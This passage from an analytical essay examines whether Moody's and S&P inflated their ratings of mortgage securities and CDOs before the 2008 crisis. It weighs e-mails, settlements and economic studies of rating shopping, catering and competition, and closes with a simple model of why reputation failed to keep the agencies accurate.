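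Moody's used the issuer's figures for each loan, including the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. It did not sample or review individual loans. Its simulations varied interest rates, state unemployment and house prices. House prices rose on average across the scenarios, and the simulations gave little weight to a steep nationwide fall.

For the Citigroup deal, the lead analyst noted that Moody's had already rated a similar package of New Century loans for Citigroup, and recommended the same protection for the senior tranches. Moody's then made adjustments for riskier loans, such as those with interest-only payments at first. Working from precedent saves time, and similar loans may well need similar protection, but if the earlier deal had too little protection, the shortfall would carry over to the new one. Finally, a committee of analysts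 and managers voted.

Even small differences in the protection an agency required were worth arguing about. If Moody's had asked for one more percentage point of protection beneath every grade, about $9.5 million would have moved from the AAA tranches to the bottom of the deal. The AAA tranches paid investors an average of 0.07 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate, while the lowest rated tranche paid 2.5 points above it, so the extra protection would have cost the deal about $230,000 a year in interest. Citigroup would have borne part of that cost because it kept some of the unrated piece, which received whatever money was left over.

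An arranger that disliked a preliminary answer could add protection, accept a lower grade, argue with the analyst or take the deal elsewhere. Rating catering begins when an agency loosens its method to avoid losing the deal. In a May 2004 e-mail released by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an S&P employee wrote "We just lost a huge Mizuho RMBS deal to Moody's" and blamed the loss on S&P's criteria. In another e-mail that year, S&P managers planned a meeting about adjusting the criteria for CDOs of real estate assets "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals". Criteria apply to all later deals of the same kind, so a concession made to keep one arranger would have been available to the rest.

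After publishing a grade, an agency was supposed to monitor the loans and lower the grade if they did badly. But by then the arranger had sold its securities, and monitoring brought in no new deals. The SEC (2008) said that the agencies' surveillance appeared to have been less robust than their initial ratings. None of the three agencies had comprehensive written procedures for rating RMBS and CDOs. They did not always record why a committee had departed from the model's result, or who had taken part in important steps. The missing records make it hard to work out why a particular tranche received AAA.

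### Market share, staffing and models

Several former Moody's analysts told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the firm had been academic and conservative until about 2000. They blamed the change on Brian Clarkson, who rose from the group that rated asset-backed securities to become president of Moody's. Under him, they said, Moody's focused less on accuracy and more on market share and "servicing the client", meaning the investment banks.

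Richard Michalek, a senior analyst who reviewed the legal documents of complex deals, described a meeting with Clarkson. He said Clarkson had asked the banks which analysts they found particularly difficult or valuable, and they had named Michalek as one who made "too many" comments on documents. Clarkson told him he had fired another analyst after clients complained that the analyst was too conservative and rigid, and asked Michalek to convince him not to do the same again. If complaints could get an analyst fired, arrangers could influence who rated their deals without a formal right to choose.

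Froeba (2010), a former senior vice president at Moody's, told the commission of a larger case, taken from a *Wall Street Journal* article of April 2008. According to the article, Clarkson quadrupled Moody's share of the RMBS market by firing or transferring nearly all the analysts in the group and bringing in others willing to apply a new method. Froeba's account was secondhand, and some witnesses may have had grievances. Michalek (2010) writes in *Statement of Richard Michalek* that his own position at Moody's disappeared in December 2007. But documents written before anyone expected an inquiry support parts of their story. In March 2000 the head of structured finance in Moody's Paris office wrote that she was leaving because she could see no strategy except to maximise market share and profit margins "with insufficient resources". In a staff survey two years later, most respondents in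 the structured finance group agreed that "writing deals was paramount" in their daily work.

Managers at Moody's had market-share targets. Eric Kolchinsky, who was in charge of rating subprime CDOs there, said senior managers e-mailed market-share figures and expected an explanation for every deal Moody's had "missed". He understood that managers who lost market share would lose their jobs. Gary Witt, another former manager, gave similar testimony, which the journalist Barr (2010) summed up in *Tunnel vision at Moody's and S&P* as an obsession with the battle against S&P. A former head of mortgage ratings at S&P said staff there collected market-share and revenue figures every month and sent them to the finance department.

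The subcommittee used a 2003 e-mail from Clarkson to show this pressure, but the e-mail is ambiguous. In it, he praised a manager whose derivatives team had rated 96 per cent of the deals in its market, against a target of 95. (A deal could carry several ratings, so more than one agency could have such a share.) The subcommittee observed that he did not appear to mention accuracy. He also wrote that Moody's share of commercial mortgage securities had fallen from 84 to 75 per cent, mainly because competitors had eased their standards. If he was right, Moody's had lost business in 2003 by being stricter than its rivals. The e-mail is still good evidence that managers watched their competitors' standards and knew that strictness could reduce their market share.

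The agencies also spent too little on the work. Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of RMBS and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. In its final report, the Commission found that the volume of CDOs Moody's had to rate increased sevenfold in the years before the crisis, while the staff rating them grew by only a small fraction of that. The number of people rating RMBS doubled, but so did the volume of work. Christopher Cox, the SEC's chairman, said that when the agencies were short of staff "they often cut corners". Managers chose these staffing levels while revenue from structured products was growing quickly.

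Moody's also introduced a model made specifically for subprime loans only after the housing market had peaked, when it had already rated thousands of subprime securities. Its staff knew that even the new model's worst scenarios were too mild. Roger Stein, who helped to develop it, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that they gave extra weight to the worst results by hand, which reduced the share of each deal that could be AAA. Staff who cared only about pleasing arrangers would have had no reason to do this. The adjustment was still far from enough. Jerome Fons, a former managing director, said that a senior structured-credit committee he sat on never discussed the declining quality of the loans.

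The delay at S&P is harder to excuse. In 2005 a colleague wrote that S&P's model needed to reflect the higher risk of subprime loans. Frank Parisi, a director in mortgage research, replied that a new version could have been ready months earlier if S&P had not had to "massage" the subprime and Alt-A figures to protect its market share. The subcommittee quotes this reply, which connects a particular technical decision to the fear of losing business, as evidence that concern for revenue affected the ratings process.

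By then, people inside the agencies had heard many warnings. In June 2005 a mortgage broker who had seen the head of S&P's RMBS group on television wrote to her about loans whose interest payments alone would take all of a borrower's gross income. That September S&P published a report called "Who Will Be Left Holding the Bag?" A year later an S&P employee reported hearing from the head of the surveillance group that losses on individual loans that had gone bad were running at close to half. The employee wanted to publish the data but thought it might be "too much of a powder keg". The agencies still kept giving AAA ratings to new deals.

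### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime RMBS tranches. On the same day S&P warned that it might downgrade 612, and within two days it had downgraded most of them, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The tranches Moody's downgraded included three from the Citigroup deal that were less than a year old. Moody's downgraded more of that deal's tranches in October and eventually all of them, including those it had rated AAA.

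The damage then spread to CDOs built from such tranches. By October Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, and it cut the grades of almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of the year. In early October someone at Moody's e-mailed the CDO group's managers that their share of deals had slipped from more than 98 per cent to 94, and asked whether this was a reason for concern. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put on notice more than 6,300 RMBS and 1,900 CDO securities, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

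Benmelech and Dlugosz counted Moody's rating changes for all kinds of structured securities. The table covers securities already rated at the start of each year. The last column measures downgrades in single steps on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA-.

| Year | Tranches upgraded | Tranches downgraded | Average downgrade, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 2,138 | 737 | 2.5 |
| 2006 | 2,495 | 885 | 2.5 |
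| 2007 | 2,834 | 6,801 | 4.7 |
| 2008, to 22 September | 1,254 | 29,545 | 5.6 |

In 2006 Moody's made nearly three upgrades for every downgrade. In 2007 and 2008 it downgraded 36,346 tranches, counting twice any that it downgraded in both years. Nearly a third of them, more than 11,000, had been AAA. Many of these fell far below A or A-, which are five and six steps down from AAA. Home equity loans or first mortgages backed 64 per cent of all the downgraded securities.

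The CDOs did especially badly. Arturo Cifuentes, a structured finance specialist, told the Senate banking committee in April 2008 that CDOs built from asset-backed securities accounted for more than 90 per cent of the American CDOs downgraded in 2007. He added that the agencies had failed twice, first on the mortgage securities and then on the CDOs made from them (Cifuentes, 2008).

Banks and insurers had kept or insured many of these CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz list write-downs of $520 billion by financial institutions up to January 2009, of which CDOs of asset-backed securities caused 42 per cent. Citigroup wrote off $34.1 billion on them, the insurer AIG $33.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion. The share prices of Moody's and of McGraw-Hill, S&P's parent company, fell by nearly 70 per cent between January 2007 and January 2009.

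The subcommittee suggested that the July downgrades may have done more than any other single event to start the crisis. It argued that earlier, more gradual downgrades would have deflated the housing bubble slowly. That is hard to prove, because borrowers would have defaulted regardless of the ratings. The commission's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but Rusch notes that four of the commission's members filed dissenting views.

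### The agencies' defence

Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told a House committee that his firm had been publishing warnings about the mortgage market since July 2003 and had adjusted its assumptions to match. Jay Siegel, a former Moody's manager who had worked on its model, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that past data might have covered falls in house prices in particular states, but the fall that came was national and lasted for several years, which was "more stressful than the statistics call for". He said Moody's had not believed there was a national housing bubble.

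These two defences can both be true, because an analyst can notice careless lending and still not expect house prices to fall across the whole country. The subcommittee's own evidence gives Siegel some support. The subcommittee quotes a 2004 report by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, as a warning that the agencies ignored. The report warned of losses on subprime loans but also called a nationwide plunge in house prices unlikely. An international group of financial supervisors examined CDOs before the crisis and found no evidence of hidden concentrations of credit risk.

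AIG employee Gene Park and some colleagues read the risks differently after spending weeks studying the mortgage CDOs that their firm was insuring. They found that the deals had come to depend almost entirely on subprime and similar loans, and early in 2006 they persuaded their managers to stop insuring new ones. AIG still completed the deals already in progress and kept insuring the earlier ones, which is why it lost so much. Park told the commission that AIG was not being paid enough for the risk, a judgement he could make without claiming to know that a crash was coming.

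The timing of the first downgrades also weakens Siegel's explanation. New subprime securities were already in trouble by July 2007, although house prices had fallen only slightly. An unprecedented fall in prices cannot explain that, though careless lending can. Siegel's explanation is more plausible for most of the AAA tranches, which were not downgraded until later, when prices had fallen further.

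The agencies also described their grades as opinions given in good faith. Moody's standard disclaimer called its ratings "statements of opinion and not statements of fact", and American courts had treated ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Calling a rating an opinion does not show whether the people who gave it believed it. Witt said that people expected too much from ratings and should never base an investment on a rating alone. That is sound advice for a large bank, but many pension funds and university endowments had neither the data nor the skill to check a mortgage security themselves, and data on individual loans was generally not available to investors.

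Cifuentes said that all the agencies had made broadly the same mistakes. That fits Abrantes-Metz's view that they mainly shared an error about house prices, but competition could also have led them to the same mistakes, if each agency relaxed its standards to match its most lenient competitor.

### E-mails and settlements

Investigators looking for misconduct chose the e-mails that the public has read. In a large office, someone is usually predicting disaster, and a prediction that came true seems better founded in hindsight. Nobody has published a random sample of the agencies' correspondence, so readers cannot tell how typical the published messages were.

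In August 2006 an S&P director complained of "rampant appraisal and underwriting fraud", and in October another expected things to get "mighty ugly next year". Both worked in the group that evaluated servicers, the companies that collect payments from borrowers. Their messages prove that people at S&P knew lending had gone badly wrong, but not that the committee members who voted for AAA knew it too, or thought their own grades were too high.

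The messages about criteria and models are better evidence, because the writers were discussing their own work and gave market share as a reason for what they did. But Parisi's reply does not show how much smaller the AAA tranches would have been under the new model. To find out, someone would have to rate the same deals with both versions of the model.

In an October 2007 e-mail to McDaniel, reproduced by the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform (2009), Moody's chief risk officer wrote that bankers, issuers and investors continually lobbied analysts with reasonable arguments, which sometimes improved the analysts' judgement and sometimes made it worse. He warned that this lobbying, combined with the firm's strong emphasis on market share and profit margins, was a risk to the quality of ratings. On this account, an analyst could lower his standards through a series of sensible-sounding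 conversations without ever deciding to inflate a rating. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations quotes a Moody's managing director who thought the errors made the firm look incompetent, or as if it had sold out for revenue, or a little of both.

The government's settlements with the two firms produced statements that did not rely on e-mails selected by investigators. The Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, accusing it of defrauding investors. In February 2015 S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government, 19 states and the District of Columbia. In an agreed statement of facts, it acknowledged that its business relationships with issuers had at least partly influenced its decisions about testing and introducing updates to its CDO model. S&P did not admit to breaking any law, but it withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for its 2011 downgrade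 of the United States.

Moody's settled with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia in January 2017 for nearly $864 million. It acknowledged using a more lenient standard for some structured securities than the one it had published, and not telling the public about the difference, but it too admitted no legal liability. Grades more generous than the published standard allowed were inflated in the sense used here, even though Moody's staff may have believed the unpublished standard was better. Because both firms settled, no court ruled on whether their analysts had believed the AAA grades they gave.

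## Were the ratings inflated or only mistaken? Studies since 2009

In October 2008 Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told a House committee that the SEC had found no evidence that his firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang (2009), in a draft of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, conceded that he seemed to be right. The SEC had examined more than two million e-mails, and the evidence of misconduct came mainly from a few embarrassing ones. Later documents and two settlements also left open whether the analysts had believed their grades. Economists cannot observe those beliefs directly, but they can compare large numbers of grades with the calculations behind them, with the customers who paid for them, and with how the securities later performed.

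### What inflation would look like in the figures

An agency that honestly underestimated the risk of a fall in house prices would have rated every deal that depended on house prices too generously, whichever bank brought it. It would also have followed its own model and published standards, because it had no reason to think them too strict. So if an agency often rated more of a deal AAA than its model supported, or gave better ratings to banks that brought it more business, a mistake about house prices cannot fully explain its ratings.

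An analyst may have good reason to depart from a model, because models leave things out, such as a deal's unusually good manager or extra protection against losses. Later performance helps to separate good judgement from favours. The securities that benefited from these departures should have done no worse than others with the same grade if the analysts were using real information, but worse if they were trying to match a competitor's offer.

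These comparisons can mislead in both directions. An analyst who never thinks about fees can still be too optimistic, depart from the model and be wrong. Comparing deals will also not reveal a standard that an agency loosened for all of them, as S&P may have done when it put off updating its mortgage model.

### CDO grades and S&P's own model

Griffin and Tang obtained one agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007; their later work makes clear that the agency was S&P. To check whether S&P's model was unusual, they built a simple simulation and gave it the same information on each pool's quality, correlation and maturity. The two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82, so S&P's model was not unusual. But the share of a deal that S&P's model supported as AAA had a correlation of only 0.49 with the share that S&P actually rated AAA.

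In 84 per cent of the deals, the AAA share was larger than the model's result, and the average addition was 12.1 percentage points. In the fifth of deals where the model supported the least AAA, its result averaged 42.6 per cent, and S&P added 26.8 points to reach 69.4. In the fifth where the model supported the most, S&P added almost nothing and the AAA share was 85.3 per cent. These additions help explain why so many different pools ended up with AAA tranches of similar size.

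The economists then found that legitimate reasons, such as an experienced manager, insurance, or collateral worth more than the debt, did not explain the additions. In the published version, Griffin and Tang (2012) report that the additions grew over time and that S&P later downgraded deals with larger additions more severely.

The 12.1 points probably overstate the favour, because the benchmark leaves out S&P's separate analysis of the deal's cash flows, which covered recoveries and surplus interest. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) explain in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that the benchmark was 100 per cent minus the default rate that a AAA tranche had to survive. This treats every defaulted asset as a total loss.

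Suppose investors recover 40 per cent of the money after a default. A pool in which half of the assets default then loses 30 per cent, so the top 70 per cent of the deal is safe, although the benchmark allows only 50. The gap is 20 points. In a better pool, where 15 per cent default, the loss is 9 per cent and the gap is 6 points. Griffin and Tang found larger additions where the model supported less AAA, and simply counting recoveries would produce that pattern without any favouritism.

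Riskier pools would also tend to suffer more downgrades, which could explain part of the link between additions and downgrades. In their 2013 paper, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang controlled for each pool's riskiness and for the interest rate investors had demanded. An addition one standard deviation larger than average still more than doubled the odds of a further downgrade by S&P.

Another result in the 2012 paper does not depend on recoveries. S&P's published standard tied each CDO grade to the default rate of corporate bonds with the same grade, but before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only the looser standard for AA. Around that month most new deals began to comply exactly with the AAA standard, while S&P's follow-up reports on older deals kept to the old practice. The looser practice departed from a published standard in the issuer's favour, and Moody's later acknowledged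 a similar departure in its settlement. The difference amounted to only about 2.7 percentage points of a deal, according to the 2009 draft. S&P also applied the looser standard to nearly every deal, so it looks more like a general practice than a favour to a particular bank.

Griffin and Tang combined the additions with the looser standard and concluded that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB grade. Their draft estimated the difference in value at $94 million per CDO, or $86 billion for the whole sample. They thought this estimate might be too low because they had examined only one part of the rating process, but it relies on the same benchmark and could just as well be too high.

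### Two departments, one model

A different comparison avoids the benchmark problem. At S&P, one group assigned ratings and dealt with the investment banks, and another monitored deals after issue. Both used the same model. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (2011), compared the two groups' inputs to the model for 355 CDOs issued between 2002 and 2007. They included only deals whose first monitoring report came within 180 days of the original rating.

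The monitoring group was stricter. It used a higher measure of correlation in 58.6 per cent of the deals and a lower one in 38.9 per cent. It judged the assets to be at least one step worse on the rating scale in 36.8 per cent of deals and at least one step better in 9.9 per cent. On average, its figures raised the default rate that a AAA tranche had to withstand from 32.5 per cent of the pool to about 34 per cent.

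Ordinary changes during those months do not seem to fully explain the gap. CDO managers often finished buying assets after an agency had graded the deal, which might have left the final pool worse than planned, but the gap also appeared in deals whose pools were complete or nearly complete from the start. It also appeared before 2007, so bad news from the mortgage market that year cannot be the whole explanation. The monitoring analysts might have been more skilled, though by common report the group that assigned grades had better pay and more staff.

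The difference in correlation, but not the difference in asset quality, predicted later downgrades. The effect was modest. A gap of one unit on the agency's measure roughly doubled the odds of a further downgrade, but the average gap was 0.116 of a unit, which corresponds to an increase in the odds of about 9 per cent.

Griffin and Tang put more weight on what S&P did with the stricter figures. When they applied the monitoring group's default rates, 19.7 per cent of the CDOs had at least one AAA tranche that failed S&P's test for the grade, yet S&P had not downgraded those tranches by the date of the report. Griffin and Tang think this suggests that S&P was protecting its high ratings. A more charitable reading is that arrangers had built their deals to pass the test by the smallest possible margin. If so, a slight change in the inputs would make many of them fail, and an agency might hesitate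 to reverse a recent grade over a point or two. Either way, the staff who dealt with the banks made the more generous assumptions, and the stricter ones proved more accurate on correlation.

### Did arrangers shop, or did the agencies cater?

If arrangers merely shopped among honest agencies, a security with only one rating would often be one that a second agency had refused to rate AAA. Such securities should then do worse than those with two ratings.

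Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for this pattern among the 30,499 securities in the pools of their 534 mortgage-related CDOs. When they compared securities of the same type and period, those with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008. Among AAA securities, the difference between those with one rating and those with two was 13.8 points. Across all grades, securities that only S&P had rated did worst. Without the adjustment for type and period, downgrades rose with the number of ratings, from 12.8 per cent of securities with one rating to 16.2 per cent of those with two and 21.8 per cent of those with three.

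They also note that when S&P revised its correlation assumptions in December 2005, it put 35 tranches from 18 deals under review, and that S&P alone had rated 14 of those deals. Analysts at Wachovia Securities had called the old assumption of zero correlation between industries implausible, and were not surprised that S&P dominated the part of the market that the assumption favoured. An arranger could have taken advantage of the assumption without asking S&P for special treatment.

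Benmelech and Dlugosz called their evidence of ratings shopping only suggestive, because more than 80 per cent of the securities had ratings from two or three agencies, and shopping for a single lenient opinion cannot explain why those ratings went wrong. But they pointed out that a bank negotiating with two agencies can threaten to drop one, so the second rating may not be independent.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang tested whether the second rating on a CDO was independent. They began with 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, whose AAA tranches were worth $1.8 trillion. Moody's and S&P both rated 84.7 per cent of this AAA debt by value. When both agencies rated a tranche and at least one rated it AAA, both gave it that rating 96.3 per cent of the time.

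Investors seem to have assumed that issuers were shopping for ratings. They demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on AAA tranches that only one of the two agencies had rated. Even at the economists' more cautious estimate of 0.04 points, a second rating would have been worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal and cost around $500,000.

The investors were wrong about which deals were safer. The odds of a further downgrade by S&P were about half as high for CDOs rated by S&P but not Moody's as for jointly rated ones. CDOs rated by Moody's but not S&P showed no clear difference in Moody's downgrades once the economists allowed for the interest rate at issue. The economists also counted notices of default, which don't depend on an agency's opinion. Trustees send them when a deal breaks conditions in its prospectus, for example by missing an interest payment. Deals with only one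 of the two ratings had little more than a third of the odds of such a notice that jointly rated deals had. Only 11 per cent of the deals had just one of the two ratings, and they may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But the result is the opposite of what shopping among honest agencies would produce.

It also seems to contradict Benmelech and Dlugosz, but they examined the securities inside the CDOs, most of them backed by home loans, and their data ended before the largest waves of downgrades. Griffin and colleagues examined the CDOs' own tranches and followed them until June 2010. Shopping may have mattered more for mortgage securities than for the CDOs built from them.

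### How different models arrived at the same grade

Griffin and colleagues could see each agency's assumptions for 716 of the jointly rated CDOs. On the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by an average of 30 per cent, and their assumed correlations by 57 per cent. When the economists ran both sets of assumptions through the same model, the share of the deal that qualified for AAA differed by an average of 6 percentage points. Moody's assumptions were more lenient in 63 per cent of cases.

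Yet the two agencies nearly always published identical AAA grades, so at least one of them must often have departed from its own calculation. The agencies did not discuss their assumptions with each other, but an arranger talking to both could pass on whatever parts of one agency's preliminary answer would help persuade the other.

The economists found that an agency added more to its own model's result when its rival's model supported more AAA. For every 10 points by which Moody's model supported more AAA than S&P's, S&P added about 7 points to its own result. When S&P's model gave the higher figure, Moody's added about 3.5 points for every 10. The economists could predict one agency's adjustment from the other's model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that each reached its opinion independently.

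S&P's figures may have an innocent explanation. S&P moved towards Moody's assumptions when those were harsher as well as when they were more lenient, and no agency needs to lower a grade to compete. S&P's analysts may have known things that Moody's model included but their own left out. Griffin and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that arrangers mostly designed their deals around Moody's model. Suppose Moody's model supports 79 per cent AAA, S&P's would allow 85, and the arranger sets the AAA tranche at 80. S&P will appear to have cut its own model's result by 5 points, although the arranger never asked for more than 80. The finished deals differed from Moody's model by an average of 6.5 points and from S&P's by 8.4, which fits this explanation.

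The agencies' later downgrades count against the innocent explanation. Both agencies downgraded the deals to which they had added more. If S&P's analysts had been drawing on real information about a deal, they would have kept using it after issue, and the deals with larger additions would not have done worse. Where S&P had originally judged a pool to be riskier than Moody's had, it also later downgraded the deal further than Moody's did, although this result weakened when the economists left out their controls for particular waves of downgrades. Each agency seems to have returned to its first opinion once it had won the business and the securities had been sold.

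The study has weak points. Moody's did not publish its model's output, so the economists had to rebuild the model from its manuals and could not check their version. They also took most of their inputs from the first monitoring reports, which the 2011 comparison had shown to be stricter than the figures at issue. But that difference averaged only 1.6 points, too small to explain disagreements of 6 points or why one agency's additions followed the other's model. Griffin and colleagues say they cannot entirely rule out other interpretations.

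The case that CDO ratings were inflated is strong. S&P used a looser standard than the one it stated, the staff closest to the customer made more favourable assumptions, and both agencies adjusted their results towards a competitor's when those were more generous. Honest error also contributed, and may well have done more damage. None of these studies shows that a CDO graded strictly by the model would have survived, because a few more points of protection will not save the AAA tranche when the pool consists of thin slices of mortgage debt that fail together.

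### Mortgage securities: favours to large clients, small losses at the top

Researchers have less direct evidence of what the agencies' models supported for RMBS, so they have mostly compared grades with the risk of the underlying loans. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) studies subprime and Alt-A deals issued between 2001 and 2007. Deals with riskier loans had smaller shares of highly rated debt, so the grades reflected some of the risk. But the agencies' standards for loans of a given risk fell between early 2005 and mid-2007. Deals with many poorly documented loans, or with loans that a simple model would have identified as risky at the time, also did worse than other deals with the same grades.

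This means that the agencies neglected information they already had, but it does not show why. An overworked agency that reused an earlier deal as its template would have missed the same warning signs as an agency that preferred not to see them. Standards also slipped at the peak of the housing boom, when an honest forecast of house prices would have been most wrong.

Comparisons between customers are more informative, because a forecasting error should not depend on who arranged a deal. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), He, Qian and Strahan found that large issuers of mortgage securities received more favourable ratings than small ones, but that their securities later performed worse. According to a summary of this work by Griffin and colleagues, large issuers also had to pay higher yields, so investors were at least partly aware of the extra risk. Large issuers may have differed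 from small ones in other ways, such as buying loans from more aggressive lenders, but the agencies could have accounted for those differences, since investors apparently did.

Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, addressed this difficulty by examining how much business each issuer gave each agency. After controlling for the risk of the deals and lasting differences between issuers, they found that agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The effect was larger for very complex deals and for deals issued during the credit boom. A shared mistake about house prices seems unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would not lead each agency to give higher ratings to its own best customers than other agencies did.

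The losses on the highest-rated mortgage securities, however, were much smaller than the downgrades had suggested. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (2018), Ospina and Uhlig followed the payments on residential mortgage-backed securities without government backing that were issued up to 2008. By the end of 2013, the AAA securities had lost an average of 2.3 per cent. AAA securities backed by subprime loans did particularly well. A small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses. They concluded that the agencies had misjudged AAA mortgage securities only modestly.

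Part of the reason is probably the cushion. In the 2006 Citigroup deal, for instance, lower tranches worth 22 per cent of the pool had to be wiped out before the AAA tranches lost any principal. The result also suggests that studies that measure performance by downgrades may exaggerate how bad the original grades were. A downgrade is only an agency's new forecast, and an agency under attack in 2008 had reasons to make that forecast gloomy.

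Michael Mandel of the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, goes further in defending the agencies. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Mandel 2020) argues that the issuer-pays model produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The report names no funder. Its main evidence from the crisis is a table showing how many of the securities in each grade in 2006 had defaulted by 2016. The table is based on the performance figures that Moody's and S&P must give the SEC.

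| Grade in 2006 | RMBS in default by 2016 | CDOs in default by 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Prime (the top category) | 22% | 19% |
| High grade | 46% | 26% |
| Medium grade | 68% | 40% |
| Below investment grade | 82% | 44% |

Mandel is right that higher grades went with fewer defaults even in the markets that the crisis hit hardest. But an agency can rank every security correctly and still grade all of them too high, and Partnoy's figures for the years before 1943 had already shown how little one can tell about the chance of default from a correct ranking. AAA was also meant to be more than a relative grade. By the S&P definition that Mandel cites, a AAA bond can withstand a downturn like the Great Depression, yet about a fifth of the securities in the top category did not survive the crisis of 2008.

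The many defaults in this table are consistent with an average loss of 2.3 per cent, because the table counts a security that falls slightly short of what it promised the same as one that pays nothing, and a small tranche the same as a large one. RMBS also look worse than CDOs in the table at every grade, probably because the CDO column includes deals backed by corporate loans, which performed much better in the crisis than those backed by mortgages.

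Mandel admits that arrangers could shop for ratings but thinks the market largely corrected for it. He argues that most buyers wanted more than one rating, which relieved the pressure on any one agency. He quotes a later study by He, Qian and Strahan, which found that mortgage tranches below AAA with a single rating lost much more than those with several, and that their yields had predicted the losses. Investors were suspicious of tranches with only one rating and demanded higher yields for the risk.

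That is reasonable evidence about single-rated mortgage securities. It does not carry over to CDOs, where jointly rated deals did worse and investors had accepted lower yields on them. Griffin and colleagues found no sign that CDO yields reflected either the agencies' additions or the differences between their models' results. Higher yields also help only buyers who understand the reason for them. A fund that must buy AAA securities, and relies on the rating to judge safety, may choose the one that pays the most.

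The evidence that RMBS ratings were inflated is fairly good when comparing large and small clients, but weaker for AAA tranches as a group, most of which repaid nearly all they owed. Lower-rated tranches performed far worse, and arrangers had used many of them to build CDOs.

### Corporate bonds and the argument over competition

According to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025), the agencies have argued that only their ratings of securitised products were inaccurate, and that the complexity of those products was the cause. But if fees influence ratings, some effect should also appear in simpler markets. S&P's change of business model in the 1970s offers an unusually clean test of this.

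Moody's began charging issuers of corporate bonds in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In between, investors paid for S&P's grades while issuers paid for Moody's, often on the same bond. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses Moody's grades as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors paid S&P, its grades were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's grades rose and the difference disappeared. Changes in the economy cannot easily explain this, since they would have affected both agencies' view of the same company.

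The increase in S&P's grades occurred only in bonds where it had more reason to please the issuer, either because it could expect larger fees or because the company's credit was weaker. The higher grades were not necessarily less accurate. S&P may have been too harsh when its subscribers were paying, and contact with paying issuers may have given its analysts better information, though better information would not obviously favour those bonds. This pattern is the best evidence that who pays can affect a grade even when the product is simple.

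It is less clear whether competition between agencies makes matters worse. Fitch grew from a minor firm in corporate ratings into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) compared industries and years in which Fitch's market share differed. Where its share was larger, Moody's and S&P gave higher grades, and those grades tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well. On this evidence, Moody's and S&P responded to competition by rating more generously.

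But Fitch did not win its customers at random. If it grew fastest in industries whose companies were becoming sounder, or where a third opinion was most useful to companies with good credit, high grades and a high Fitch share would appear together without either causing the other. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, reexamined the relationship with controls for unobserved differences between industries. They found no link between Fitch's share and the level of the grades, and concluded that competition had not inflated them.

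Other work on corporate bonds, which Griffin and colleagues review, does not settle the dispute. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that the agency DBRS gave more optimistic grades while it was still seeking official recognition, which looks like an attempt to attract issuers. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2012) found some ratings shopping near the line between investment grade and junk, where a one-step difference in grade matters most to an issuer. Xia (2012), by contrast, found that competition from the agency Egan-Jones improved S&P's grades. Investors pay Egan-Jones, so it has no need to attract issuers with generous grades. The effect of competition may depend more on whether agencies compete for issuers or investors than on how many competitors there are.

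Griffin and colleagues conclude from their CDO study that more competition under issuer-pays could make ratings worse unless other things change too. The CDO market is a better place to look for this effect than the corporate bond market, because a few banks controlled most of the deals and the economists could compare each agency's rating with the result of its rival's model for the same security. In corporate bonds, an agency has thousands of customers, and any effect is small enough that competent economists disagree about whether it exists.

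Corporate grades also fell less sharply in a downturn. In the recession of the early 2000s, agencies downgraded more than 30 per cent of outstanding corporate bonds at least once, according to Benmelech and Dlugosz, but by an average of only 1.8 steps. The average downgrade of a structured security in 2008 was more than three times as large. Fees may have raised corporate grades slightly, but nothing in that record suggests errors as large as those in mortgage securities and CDOs.

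## Why reputation did not keep the agencies accurate: models and tests since 2009

Before 2008, defenders of the issuer-pays model argued that no fee was worth an agency's reputation. Whether they were right depends on a few quantities, as a small example with invented figures shows.

An agency receives one deal a year and earns a fee of 1 if it grades the deal AAA. Half of the deals are bad, and the agency can tell which ones. Money received next year is worth 0.9 times as much as money received today. If investors catch the agency giving AAA to a bad deal, nobody hires it again.

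An honest agency turns the bad deals away and earns an average of 0.5 a year for ever, which is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 today. An agency that inflates its ratings takes the fee every year but may not survive. If investors catch half of the bad deals, it has a 75 per cent chance of surviving each year, and its business is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.75), or about 3.1, which is less than the honest agency's. If investors catch only one bad deal in ten, the chance of survival rises to 95 per cent and the inflating agency is worth about 6.9, which is more than the honest one.

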